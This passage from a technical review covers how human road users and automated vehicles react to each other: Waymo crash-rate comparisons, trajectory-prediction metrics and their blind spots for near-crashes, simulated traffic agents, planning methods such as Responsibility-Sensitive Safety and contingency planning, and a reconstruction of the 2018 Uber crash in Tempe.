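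The researchers tested the model on 1,280 interactions in linked simulators, where 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian. They varied the timing and whether there was a zebra crossing. The model predicted well how these changes affected who went first, although it had not been fitted to these data. This is stronger evidence than Siebinga and colleagues' fit, but it concerns only who gives way. In some versions of the model, a road user got stuck standing still, and the researchers excluded these versions before making the predictions.

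### Do people treat automated vehicles differently?

All these models assume that people respond to an automated vehicle much as they do to a human driver. Crash records provide a partial test of this assumption for the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended the Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, and the Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

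These figures help explain Jang's finding that other vehicles run into automated ones about eight times as often as the reverse. Automated cars are struck 0.60 times as often as human-driven cars and strike others 0.09 times as often. If human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often, the ratio for automated cars is almost seven to one. It is high because automated cars so rarely hit others, not because they are hit more often.

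Operators must report even minor contacts, so Teoh and colleagues read the incident descriptions and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared these with police-recorded crashes of human drivers. People do not report every crash they reasonably could, so the comparison probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

A lower rate could mean that following drivers are more careful around Waymo cars, or that Waymo cars brake less abruptly and so create fewer conflicts, while the drivers behind respond as usual. To tell which, researchers would need to compare how following drivers respond to the same braking by Waymo and human-driven cars.

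Simulators can keep the car's behaviour constant. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, 2023) describes an experiment in which 30 people decided whether to overtake a slow truck as another car approached. In one session, the oncoming car was visibly automated. In the other, an experimenter sat at a disconnected steering wheel and pretended to drive it. The oncoming car followed the same programmed movements in both sessions, and how often participants overtook did not differ significantly between them.

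This result does not rule out a difference. From the reported standard error, the odds of overtaking in front of the human-driven car could be anywhere from about a third to 1.7 times the odds for the automated one. In two of the earlier experiments that Mohammad reviews, drivers accepted more gaps in front of automated vehicles, but both experiments had influenced participants' views of these vehicles beforehand. Three experiments that avoided this found no significant difference. People's beliefs about automated vehicles may therefore matter more than whether a vehicle is labelled as automated.

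People respond to differences in how other cars drive. In Scarì and colleagues' experiment, 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, although nobody had told them that some were automated. Seven said they became more cautious around them, while five tried to get ahead. An automated vehicle with an unusual driving style could therefore make some drivers easier to predict and others harder.

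*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three automated cars at virtual junctions where it was unclear who should yield. One responded to the participant's behaviour in a familiar way, one always yielded and one never did. Drivers had a better experience with the responsive car, but that does not mean it was safer. Drivers who learn that a car always yields have good reason to pull out in front of it.

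There is much more research on pedestrians crossing in front of automated vehicles, but Scarì and colleagues point out that the vehicles in these studies usually follow pre-recorded paths. Such experiments can show how people respond to an automated vehicle, but not what happens when the vehicle also responds to them.

### Few of these encounters were emergencies

Nearly all the evidence on mutual reactions comes from ordinary negotiation. Siebinga and colleagues' 990 merges, Markkula and colleagues' 1,280 crossings and Mohammad's 3,438 overtaking decisions mostly concern who goes first. Of the studies here, only the hill experiment, with 16 pairs, put two people into an emergency in which both could react.

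The larger experiments produced some emergencies, but the researchers left them out of their main analyses. Siebinga and colleagues excluded the 28 human collisions, Scarì and colleagues excluded 14, and Mohammad excluded 19 trials that ended in a crash. Excluding them makes sense in a study of normal driving, but those trials would show how a negotiation breaks down, which a model of near-crashes has to reproduce.

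The results may not carry over to near-crashes, because communicating takes time. One driver has to move, the other has to notice and respond, and the first has to notice that response. If each response takes 0.8 s, the first driver cannot act on the other's reply until 1.6 s after the first move. Two merging drivers with 5 s can complete this exchange about three times, but drivers who meet at the top of a hill with 1.2 s cannot complete it once. When there is so little time, a model of what people do by reflex or convention may be more useful than a model of negotiation.

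With 2 or 3 s of viewing time, each driver can respond to the other's first move but may have no time to correct a second mistake. Dodging to the same side could then be especially dangerous. The closest evidence comes from a single pair of drivers who saw each other early on the hill. Hancock and de Ridder planned further experiments with longer viewing times.

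## Can predictors learned from ordinary driving foresee emergencies?

The negotiation models above each cover one kind of encounter, such as a merge or a crossing. An automated vehicle has to predict what everyone around it will do on any street, so developers usually train a neural network on recorded traffic, almost all of which is uneventful.

### What a predictor learns

A trajectory predictor uses the recent positions and speeds of the road users around the vehicle, their types, and usually a map of the lanes. It predicts several possible paths for each road user, often with a probability for each path. In Argoverse 2, a large data set recorded mostly in the United States, the standard task is to predict 6 s of movement from the preceding 5 s.

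During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until its output matches what the recorded road users did next as closely as possible. The recordings don't include the reasons for their actions.

Suppose half of the drivers who meet an obstacle swerve 2 m to the left and half swerve 2 m to the right. If the network can predict only one path and is trained to minimise the squared error, its best prediction is straight ahead, which no driver chose. Predicting several paths avoids this problem.

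### How average scores hide emergencies

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted positions x̂ and the actual positions x over the T steps of the prediction. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σ |x̂_t − x_t|, FDE = |x̂_T − x_T|.

If the predictor gives several paths, researchers usually report only the error of the best one, as minADE or minFDE. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends close enough to the true endpoint, usually within 2 m. The negative log-likelihood is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened.

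A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency stops after 12 m. A predictor that expects it to keep its speed puts it 42 m down the road after 3 s, an FDE of 30 m. If a predictor instead outputs six paths and gives the emergency stop a probability of 1%, the minFDE is close to zero and the case does not count as a miss, although a planner that weights paths by probability would hardly allow for the stop. Only the likelihood reflects this problem, with −ln p at 4.6, compared with 0.7 if the predictor had given the stop a probability of 50%.

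All these scores are averages over scenes. If one scene in 10,000 is a near-crash and the predictor is 5 m off there, that scene adds only 0.0005 m to the average error. Training usually minimises a similar average, so learning to predict near-crashes barely reduces the training loss.

Trivial changes in setup can have larger effects than the near-crash above. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) compared four predictors under identical conditions. When they sampled the input every 0.1 s instead of every 0.25 s, the minADE of one of them, Wayformer, rose from 0.826 to 0.881 m, 110 times the effect of the near-crash. They also trained each predictor on nine different divisions of the data, and some rankings depended on the division. A predictor could therefore get much worse at emergencies without dropping in a leaderboard's ranking.

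Scoring each road user separately also hides conflicts, because the best predicted path for one car may run through the one for another. Wayformer's error rose from 0.83 to 1.73 m when a single set of predicted paths had to fit everyone in the scene.

*Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) also argues that the usual scores miss failures in safety-critical scenes. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes scoring predictions according to how critical the scene is, since a planner needs predictions that cover more of the possible paths when a crash is likely. A second network rates each scene, so its errors also affect the score.

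### Do learned predictions resemble human driving?

*Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed the output of three predictors as if it were data from human drivers. The predictors received 3 s of movement from two American motorways and predicted the next 5 s. Their typical errors after 5 s were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 m.

All three predictors reproduced almost perfectly which vehicle goes first at a merge. One of them doesn't use information about surrounding traffic, so this pattern seems to follow from speeds and distances alone. The predictors were worse at "courtesy" lane changes, in which a driver on the motorway moves over for someone joining it. The predictor with the smallest position error predicted the fewest of these lane changes. It also did badly on the busier motorway, where its predicted paths came within 30 cm of another vehicle more often than real drivers did.

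Some of these close passes are position errors, since a predicted path that is a few metres off in dense traffic will often overlap a neighbouring vehicle. They still matter because a planner may brake for a collision that was never going to happen. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) therefore reports a "false crash rate", the share of predicted paths that hit another vehicle when the real path did not.

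A predictor built on cognitive theory might predict unusual behaviour better. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023), using a version of Markkula and colleagues' model of how two road users interpret each other's behaviour. The task was to predict whether a driver would go in front of a car with priority, using data from two driving simulators and from drone recordings of German roundabouts. They compared the model with a logistic regression and with Trajectron++, a neural network.

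The researchers split the data into training and test sets at random ten times. They also made one split whose test set contained the smallest gaps that drivers had accepted and the largest they had rejected. On the random splits of the roundabout data, the cognitive model had an average displacement error of 1.08 m, compared with 1.43 m for Trajectron++ and 1.33 m for the regression. On the split that tested these unusual decisions, the cognitive model beat the regression in most comparisons but was never significantly better than Trajectron++, which was better in two of eleven.

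So the theory-based cognitive model made more robust predictions than a regression, but not more robust ones than a neural network. The comparison was somewhat artificial, because every model received only two time steps of movement, the most the cognitive model can use. The cognitive model also predicts only whether and when the driver goes. Trajectron++ itself, trained separately on accepted and rejected gaps, was used to turn these predictions into paths.

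An emergency differs from the training data even more than an unusually small gap does. The *STEP* experiments give some idea of how predictors perform when the data change, although the change was to a new place rather than a new danger. The table shows Wayformer's results.

| Trained on | Tested on | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 0.83 m | 1.37 m | 9% |
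| Argoverse 2 | German roundabouts | 3.21 m | 8.07 m | 62% |
| German roundabouts | German roundabouts | 1.36 m | 2.98 m | 26% |
| Argoverse 2, then briefly roundabouts | German roundabouts | 1.27 m | 2.68 m | 19% |

Even without training on roundabouts, Wayformer ranked drivers very well by how likely they were to go first. But its probabilities, which a planner also needs, were poor. They differed from how often drivers actually went first by an average of 0.5, and further training on roundabouts did not reduce the difference.

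*SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict the way drivers move aside for an emergency vehicle. On average across seven kinds of scene, none of the five published networks tested was more accurate than assuming that every car keeps its current velocity. The networks were trained only on other data sets, so the unfamiliar setting may explain part of the failure.

### Too few near-crashes to learn from

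The large public data sets contain very few emergencies. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 103,354 segments of 20 s, or 574 hours. SHRP2 recorded roughly one near-crash per 18,500 miles. At that rate and an average of 30 mph, 574 hours would contain about one near-crash involving the recording vehicle. The real number is probably higher, because Waymo selected the segments and they also show conflicts between other road users. Recordings of crashes are even scarcer. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) presents a data set of motorway crashes filmed from the roadside, which contains ten sequences.

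Operators can search their own logs for near-crashes. At SHRP2's rate, Waymo's 220.6 million driverless miles would include about 12,000, although an automated car's driving style changes which conflicts arise. A measure of surprise computed from a predictor could also find near-crashes that a search for hard braking misses.

Dashcams are another source of data. With *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025) released 1,500 clips of crashes, near-crashes and normal driving. They marked when each event happened and when it first became predictable. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a larger collection with 4.5 times as many labelled examples for learning rare situations. Systems trained on such clips estimate whether a collision is coming, but they do not predict what the people involved will do. Predicting that would require those people's exact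 positions.

Developers can also train the network on rare scenes more often. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) uses motorway data from a day with a crash and raises the share of unusual paths to 10% in both training and testing. A path counts as unusual if a simple model predicted it badly, so unusual paths are not necessarily dangerous.

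Oversampling near-crashes also distorts the predicted probabilities. If near-crashes are one in 10,000 scenes on the road but one in ten in training, the network overestimates their odds by a factor of about 1,100. When it predicts a 50% chance of a near-crash, the true chance is about 0.1%. Developers can correct for this if they know both rates, but without the correction the vehicle would brake far too often.

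The measured gains from such training are modest. *SAIL* (2026) adapts training to rare paths in nuScenes, a data set of 1,000 urban scenes, and finds that errors generally grow with collision risk. For the riskiest 1% of paths, its minimum final displacement error (minFDE) after 6 s was 1.50 m, 9.1% lower than a competing method's. But nuScenes contains less than six hours of driving, so even its riskiest 1% is probably mostly ordinary driving.

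### Generating the missing scenes

Software can also turn ordinary scenes into crashes, but many generators steer a vehicle into the collision with no attempt to avoid it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that the vehicles in two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating until impact. Their system, CrashSim, looks up a similar real crash reconstructed from SHRP2 and makes the generated vehicles match how the real ones moved relative to each other and the timing of the crash's stages.

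In the real crashes, emergency response took up 32% of the sequence. The share was 22% in CrashSim and 12% when the researchers removed the real examples, so these examples closed half of the gap with real crashes. The generated scenes also separated good planners from bad ones, with the scores of five planners differing by 0.58 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.08 in ordinary scenes. Peng and colleagues leave training on the generated scenes to future work, so it is unknown whether such training improves predictions.

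*SimScale* (2025) trains planners on simulated rare scenes, including near-collisions. In one comparison, making the surrounding vehicles react to the automated one raised a planner's score from 43.7 to 44.4, and from 45.6 to 46.7 with a different image-processing network. These gains are small, but the simulation with reactive vehicles provided fewer training scenes.

World models generate the future scene itself, often as video. *ReactDrive* (2026) generates video in which other road users respond when the automated vehicle does something different from the recording. Human raters preferred its videos to those of competing models, and fewer of its frames showed a likely collision, though fewer collisions do not necessarily make a video more realistic. The physics can also be wrong. In an example from *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026), a car in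 a mild crash lost its shape until the researchers trained the model further on crash videos.

### Recognising a hazard without braking

Some newer systems plan the car's own path directly from camera images. Vision-language-action models build on networks trained on images and text, and some produce written reasoning before planning the path. World-action models build on video generators. Developers hope that this broad training will help in rare situations.

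*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these systems by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, at the position the vehicle would reach 0.5 to 2 s later, and comparing each system's plan with its plan for the original images. The vehicles were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. At a steady 40 km/h, an object 2 s ahead is 22 m away, and braking at 8 m/s² would stop the vehicle in 8 m.

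The table shows how many percentage points seeing the object 2 s ahead added to the share of plans that stayed on the road and caused no collision. The scenes come from NAVSIM, the data set used to train every model except the two Alpamayo models.

| System | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
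| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Alpamayo 1.5 did best in scenes from its own training source with a standing pedestrian, but 62% of its plans there were still unsafe. The pedestrian often appeared in the Alpamayo models' written reasoning, but most of the planned paths failed to avoid them. Describing a hazard and braking for it are apparently separate skills, and recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of such braking.

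To fix this, the researchers briefly trained the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path on edited scenes. ReCogDrive then braked hard, even in completely real scenes and for kinds of object not in the training scenes, and its ordinary driving hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence here that a few artificial emergencies can make up for missing data. However, the inserted pedestrians stood still or walked at a constant speed, so ReCogDrive learned to brake for an obstacle, not to predict whether a frightened person will freeze or run.

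### Cognitive mechanisms inside a network

Hybrid models are meant to combine a neural network's flexibility with a theory of how people behave. *Smooth-Trajectron++* (2023) smooths the weights that Trajectron++ gives to surrounding road users, so that they cannot jump from one moment to the next, much as people cannot switch their attention instantly. On a test set of unusual lane-change decisions, most smoothed versions did better than the original Trajectron++, and the version with the strongest smoothing did about as well as the original.

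*CPSOR-GCN* (2023) builds a network around the psychological theory that a stimulus changes a driver's internal state, which then shapes the response. That state could include fright, which the reward-based pedestrian models leave out. But a vehicle can't observe another driver's fright and would have to infer it from the situation.

The mechanisms that mattered most in the active inference model, such as evidence accumulation, would be natural candidates to include in a hybrid. Hybrids reduce the need for near-crash data but don't remove it, because testing one would require recordings of real evasive manoeuvres.

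### How realistic are simulated agents?

Simulated agents use similar networks, but they have to keep producing movement as the scene changes. The main benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). The task, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, is to take 1 s of recorded movement and simulate 32 versions of the next 8 s for every agent in the scene, including the automated vehicle.

The benchmark compares ten features of the simulated movement with the recording. They include speed, acceleration, TTC, collisions and leaving the road. For each feature, it makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability p(f_t) of the recorded value f_t at each step. The feature's score is

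m = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(f_t)],

and the final score is a weighted average of these.

Agents that keep a constant velocity score 0.399, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scores 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Two of the best learned agents, *AutoWorld* (2026) and *RLFTSim* (2026), score 0.7865 and 0.7857. RLFTSim was trained with the benchmark's own score as its reward. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

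The best agents may be near the highest achievable score. Cornelisse found in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that replaying the recorded paths exactly scores only 0.820 on a sample with no recorded collisions or road departures. The score is below 1 because the histograms pool values from all time steps, which also means that an agent that brakes at the wrong moment can score as well as one that brakes on time.

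Collisions carry a quarter of the score's total weight, but the score is still too coarse to measure how often agents crash. When Cornelisse added a collision to all 32 versions, the score fell by 0.25, so a collision in just one version should lower it by about 0.008. Agents that crashed in one of every 32 versions would have a collision every four minutes.

Labelling errors add to the problem. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors. An agent that copied the recorded paths but never crashed or left the road would score 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

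Other agents show the same conflict between realism and safety. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares an agent that imitates recordings with agents that learn mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitating agent scored higher on realism (0.755 against 0.725), but it collided more and completed fewer of its trips.

### Realistic driving, unrealistic reactions

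In WOSAC, the same model controls the automated vehicle and everyone else, so it can coordinate them. In a safety test, the vehicle runs its own software and may do something the model did not predict. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation in 2,636 scenes by giving the automated vehicle a new path, such as a different turn or an unexpected stop, that would force others to react. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one collided with the automated vehicle in 83% of the scenes.

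The learned agents did much better than that, but far worse than on the standard task. TrajTok, the model that won WOSAC in 2025, caused 0.0099 collisions with the automated vehicle per scene (about one in 100 scenes) when it controlled everyone, and 0.1407 (about one in seven) when the vehicle followed its new path. More realistic models did not always react better. One model was more realistic than its predecessor but reacted slightly worse.

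The new scenes were meant to be harder, so some increase was inevitable. The researchers checked by hand that other road users could reasonably avoid the conflicts, but they did not compare the agents with human drivers. The result therefore shows that these agents often fail to react, but it doesn't measure exactly how much worse they are than people.

The agents react poorly partly because the recordings lack surprising manoeuvres and partly because of how often the agents update their plans. Updating more than once a second generally improved their reactions, because they took the vehicle's new path into account sooner. The delay between updates is a setting of the simulation, unlike a human driver's response time.

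Simpler agents are biased too. Montali and colleagues point out that replayed vehicles seem far too aggressive because they never give way, while rule-based agents are too accommodating. Rule-based agents can also react too late. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), they had a higher rate of collisions with the automated vehicle in complex traffic.

Such biases can change which software looks safer. Suppose version A of an automated vehicle's software brakes abruptly in front of a following driver 10 times per 100,000 miles and causes no other conflicts. Version B does so 5 times but also has 0.3 other collisions. If real drivers fail to stop in time in 1% of these cases, A has 0.1 collisions per 100,000 miles and B has 0.35. If simulated drivers fail in 14% of cases, A has 1.4 collisions in simulation and B has 1.0, so the developer would choose B even though it causes more collisions on the road.

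## How does a prediction about a person become a driving decision?

Suppose a predictor gives the driver ahead a 1% chance of making an emergency stop. To decide whether to slow down, the planner also has to compare how bad a collision would be with how bad slowing down would be. Two vehicles with the same predictor may act differently because their planners weigh these outcomes differently.

### The planning loop

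Most planners repeat a short cycle several times a second. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a simple planner that controls only the car's speed in a single lane. Its cycle runs as follows.

1. The planner samples 128 smooth speed profiles that the car could follow from its current speed and acceleration.
2. It predicts the road users it can see, here by assuming that they keep their speed. It also calculates every position that they, or anyone hidden from the sensors, could reach.
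3. It discards a profile if the car would hit a predicted road user, or if the car could no longer stop safely should others do something else within their assumed limits.
4. It gives each remaining profile a cost and keeps the cheapest one in each of 32 speed ranges.
5. It extends each of these with another 128 profiles and repeats the checks until the plans reach 5 s ahead. The car follows the cheapest plan for 0.2 s, and the cycle starts again.

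One cycle can involve up to 16,512 profiles. The cost per second is

j² + (v − v*)²,

where j is the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), v is the speed and v* is the desired speed. Driving 5 m/s too slowly therefore costs as much as a jerk of 5 m/s³. Collisions do not appear in the cost because step 3 has already ruled them out. If no profile survives, the car makes the emergency stop that the planner checked in the previous cycle.

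This planner uses the likely future to find the best-scoring plan and the possible futures to decide which plans to allow. Other planners use only one of these, or assign a probability to each of several futures.

### Worst-case bounds

A planner can ignore probabilities and guard against the worst that others might do. But *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a driver who prepared for everything physically possible could not drive at all. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, replaces the worst case with limits that people can reasonably assume on what others will do.

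For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_r or more. The front car brakes at b_f at most.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

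| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops dead | 65 m |

The assumption about how hard the automated vehicle will brake matters more here than the one about the driver ahead. Assuming that the vehicle will brake at 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap it needs, but it must then brake that hard whenever the gap becomes too short.

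A car that always responds this way will never hit the car in front, provided the front car stays within its limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction from one safe moment to the next, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for movement along the lane. Neither proof applies if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead.

RSS checks each pair of cars separately, and the vehicle obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Checking in pairs keeps the calculation fast, but it works only because the rule on following distance gives the front car no duty to the car behind. If the front car had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, this could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead. The front car's limits under this rule therefore don't depend on the distance to the driver behind, although under a separate RSS principle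 a car should avoid an accident only if it can do so without causing another.

### What others can be expected to do

In 2022, IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 2846, a standard on choosing these limits. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists the quantities that a developer must limit in each of several common situations. The only quantity listed for the car ahead is its maximum deceleration, while those for a pedestrian crossing the road include maximum speed and maximum response time.

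The choice of maximum speed makes a large difference. In the published measurements summarised in the slides, pedestrians reached at most 1.8 m/s when walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s when crossing illegally at junctions and 12.4 m/s when running. At these speeds, they would cover 3.6, 9.2 and 24.8 m in 2 s. With the highest bound, a vehicle would have to assume that anyone within 25 m of its path might be in front of it 2 s later.

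A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose and validate such values. According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. In the slides, the situations with a leading or oncoming vehicle also presuppose that the automated vehicle can avoid a collision without an emergency manoeuvre. The assumptions for these situations are meant to keep a vehicle out of near-crashes and give little guidance once it is in one.

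### An oncoming car that may not return

Suppose an automated vehicle and a human-driven car approach each other on a two-lane road with a hard shoulder, each travelling at 15 m/s. The human driver has drifted fully into the automated vehicle's lane and may or may not return. The cars are 90 m apart and will meet in 3 s.

The RSS safe distance for oncoming cars is the sum of the distances both need to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the driver on the wrong side to brake harder. If that driver brakes at 6 m/s² and the automated vehicle at 4 m/s², with the same ρ and a as before, the safe distance is 69 m. When the cars are 90 m apart, the rule doesn't require the automated vehicle to respond until 0.7 s later, when the gap has shrunk to 69 m.

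This is not the worst case, because the formula assumes that the human driver brakes too. If the driver has fallen asleep and the automated vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² from 69 m without delay, the cars still collide at a closing speed of about 67 km/h. The automated vehicle could avoid the collision only by steering onto the shoulder.

A planner that minimises expected cost multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The costs below are invented for illustration.

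| Plan | Cost if the driver returns | Cost if the driver keeps coming |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10,000 |
| Move onto the shoulder now | 30 | 30 |
| Brake for 1 s, then decide | 5 | 40 |

If the driver has a 10% chance of keeping going, the plan to carry on has an expected penalty of 1,000, while the plan to move onto the shoulder has a penalty of 30. Given only these two plans, the planner would carry on only if that chance were below 0.3%.

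Averaging over all outcomes can make a small chance of disaster look acceptable, so some planners use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. If an action has a 1% chance of a penalty of 10,000 and otherwise no penalty, its average penalty is 100 over all outcomes but 2,000 over the worst 5%.

The last row of the table shows a contingency plan, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* as a tree. The vehicle follows the shared trunk now, and there is a branch for each intention the other driver may have. The vehicle must act the same way in two possible futures until it can tell them apart.

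Here, the trunk is 1 s of braking at 3 m/s². After that, the cars are 61.5 m apart and have 2.3 s left before a collision, compared with 2.0 s if the vehicle had kept its speed. A 2 m sidestep at 6 m/s² takes 0.8 s, so the vehicle can still reach the shoulder. If the driver has returned, the vehicle speeds up again. With a 10% chance that the driver keeps coming, the expected cost is 8.5, much less than for either fixed plan.

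The advantage depends on learning the other driver's intention while there is still time to act on it. In the medium variant of Johnson and colleagues' experiment, many drivers switched sides too late to escape. A vehicle that reacts faster can wait a little longer, but it must still stop waiting at the right time. Zheng and colleagues note that many planners fix the branching time in advance, which can make the vehicle too cautious or make it act too late.

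The planner also prepares only for the futures in its tree. No branch covers the case where the drifting driver panics and heads for the same shoulder. Adding branches takes computing time, and five road users with two possible intentions each already produce 32 combinations.

Contingency planning can be combined with either of the other approaches. A planner can weight the branches by probability, or it can require a safe branch for everything within the assumed limits, as Nyberg and colleagues' planner does.

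### Slowing down before there is a conflict

A vehicle can also prepare for people it has not detected. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a desired speed of 15 m/s. Its view ahead shrank from 50 m to 15 m. The car could brake at 5 m/s² after one 0.2 s planning cycle, so it needed 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. It would have to slow to about 11 m/s to be able to stop within the 15 m it could see.

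One study compared three versions of a planner on a road with a crest that could hide a stationary car. The first considered only visible road users, stayed near 15 m/s and could not stop for a car behind the crest. The second had a safety filter that checked the finished plan against possible hidden cars. This version drove normally for 2 s and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third, the full planner, took the filter into account while planning, so it slowed down early and the filter never had to intervene.

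The filter and the full planner both prevented the collision, but the filtered car would have made an emergency stop for no reason visible to a driver behind it. Slowing early adds about a second for every 50 m the car drives at 11 instead of 15 m/s. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and no hidden oncoming car in the same lane. Allowing for such a car would have required a much lower speed.

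Automated cars need similar caution in places where children are likely to be. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after the Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). NHTSA noted that the crash happened within two blocks of a primary school during drop-off hours (SlashGear, *'Horrifying Wake Up Call'*).

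According to Waymo, its car was travelling at 17 mph before braking and 6 mph at impact. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 mph (√(17² − 6²)). The figures are rounded, and the child might have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived. But they suggest that driving 1 or 2 mph slower before the child appeared could have resulted in a near-crash instead of a collision.

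Erratic drivers also justify an extra margin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for different road users and conditions. If a vehicle assumes that a weaving driver ahead might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it adds 5 m to the 40 m gap calculated above. The longer gap has little downside on an open road, but in dense traffic other drivers may move into it.

### The Tempe crash

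On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An ADS was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the system did. The last column of the table, calculated from the speeds in the report, shows how hard the car would have had to brake, steadily and with no delay, to stop in time.

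| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the way | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the way | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the way | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the way | 6.8 m/s² |
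| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for gentle braking. But whenever the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continually classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

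At 1.5 s, the system planned to steer round her on the right, which would have made sense if she had been standing still. But she was walking from left to right, and by 1.2 s she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

The planning rules then made matters worse. Avoiding the collision now required braking harder than 7 m/s², the most the system was allowed to use. Uber had programmed the system to wait 1 s before braking in such an emergency, while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. By the end of it, the collision was unavoidable, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 s before impact. The operator had been looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, until about a second before impact.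 The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

If the car had instead braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. A correct prediction 2.6 s before impact would have let the car stop with about 8 m to spare, within all of Uber's limits.

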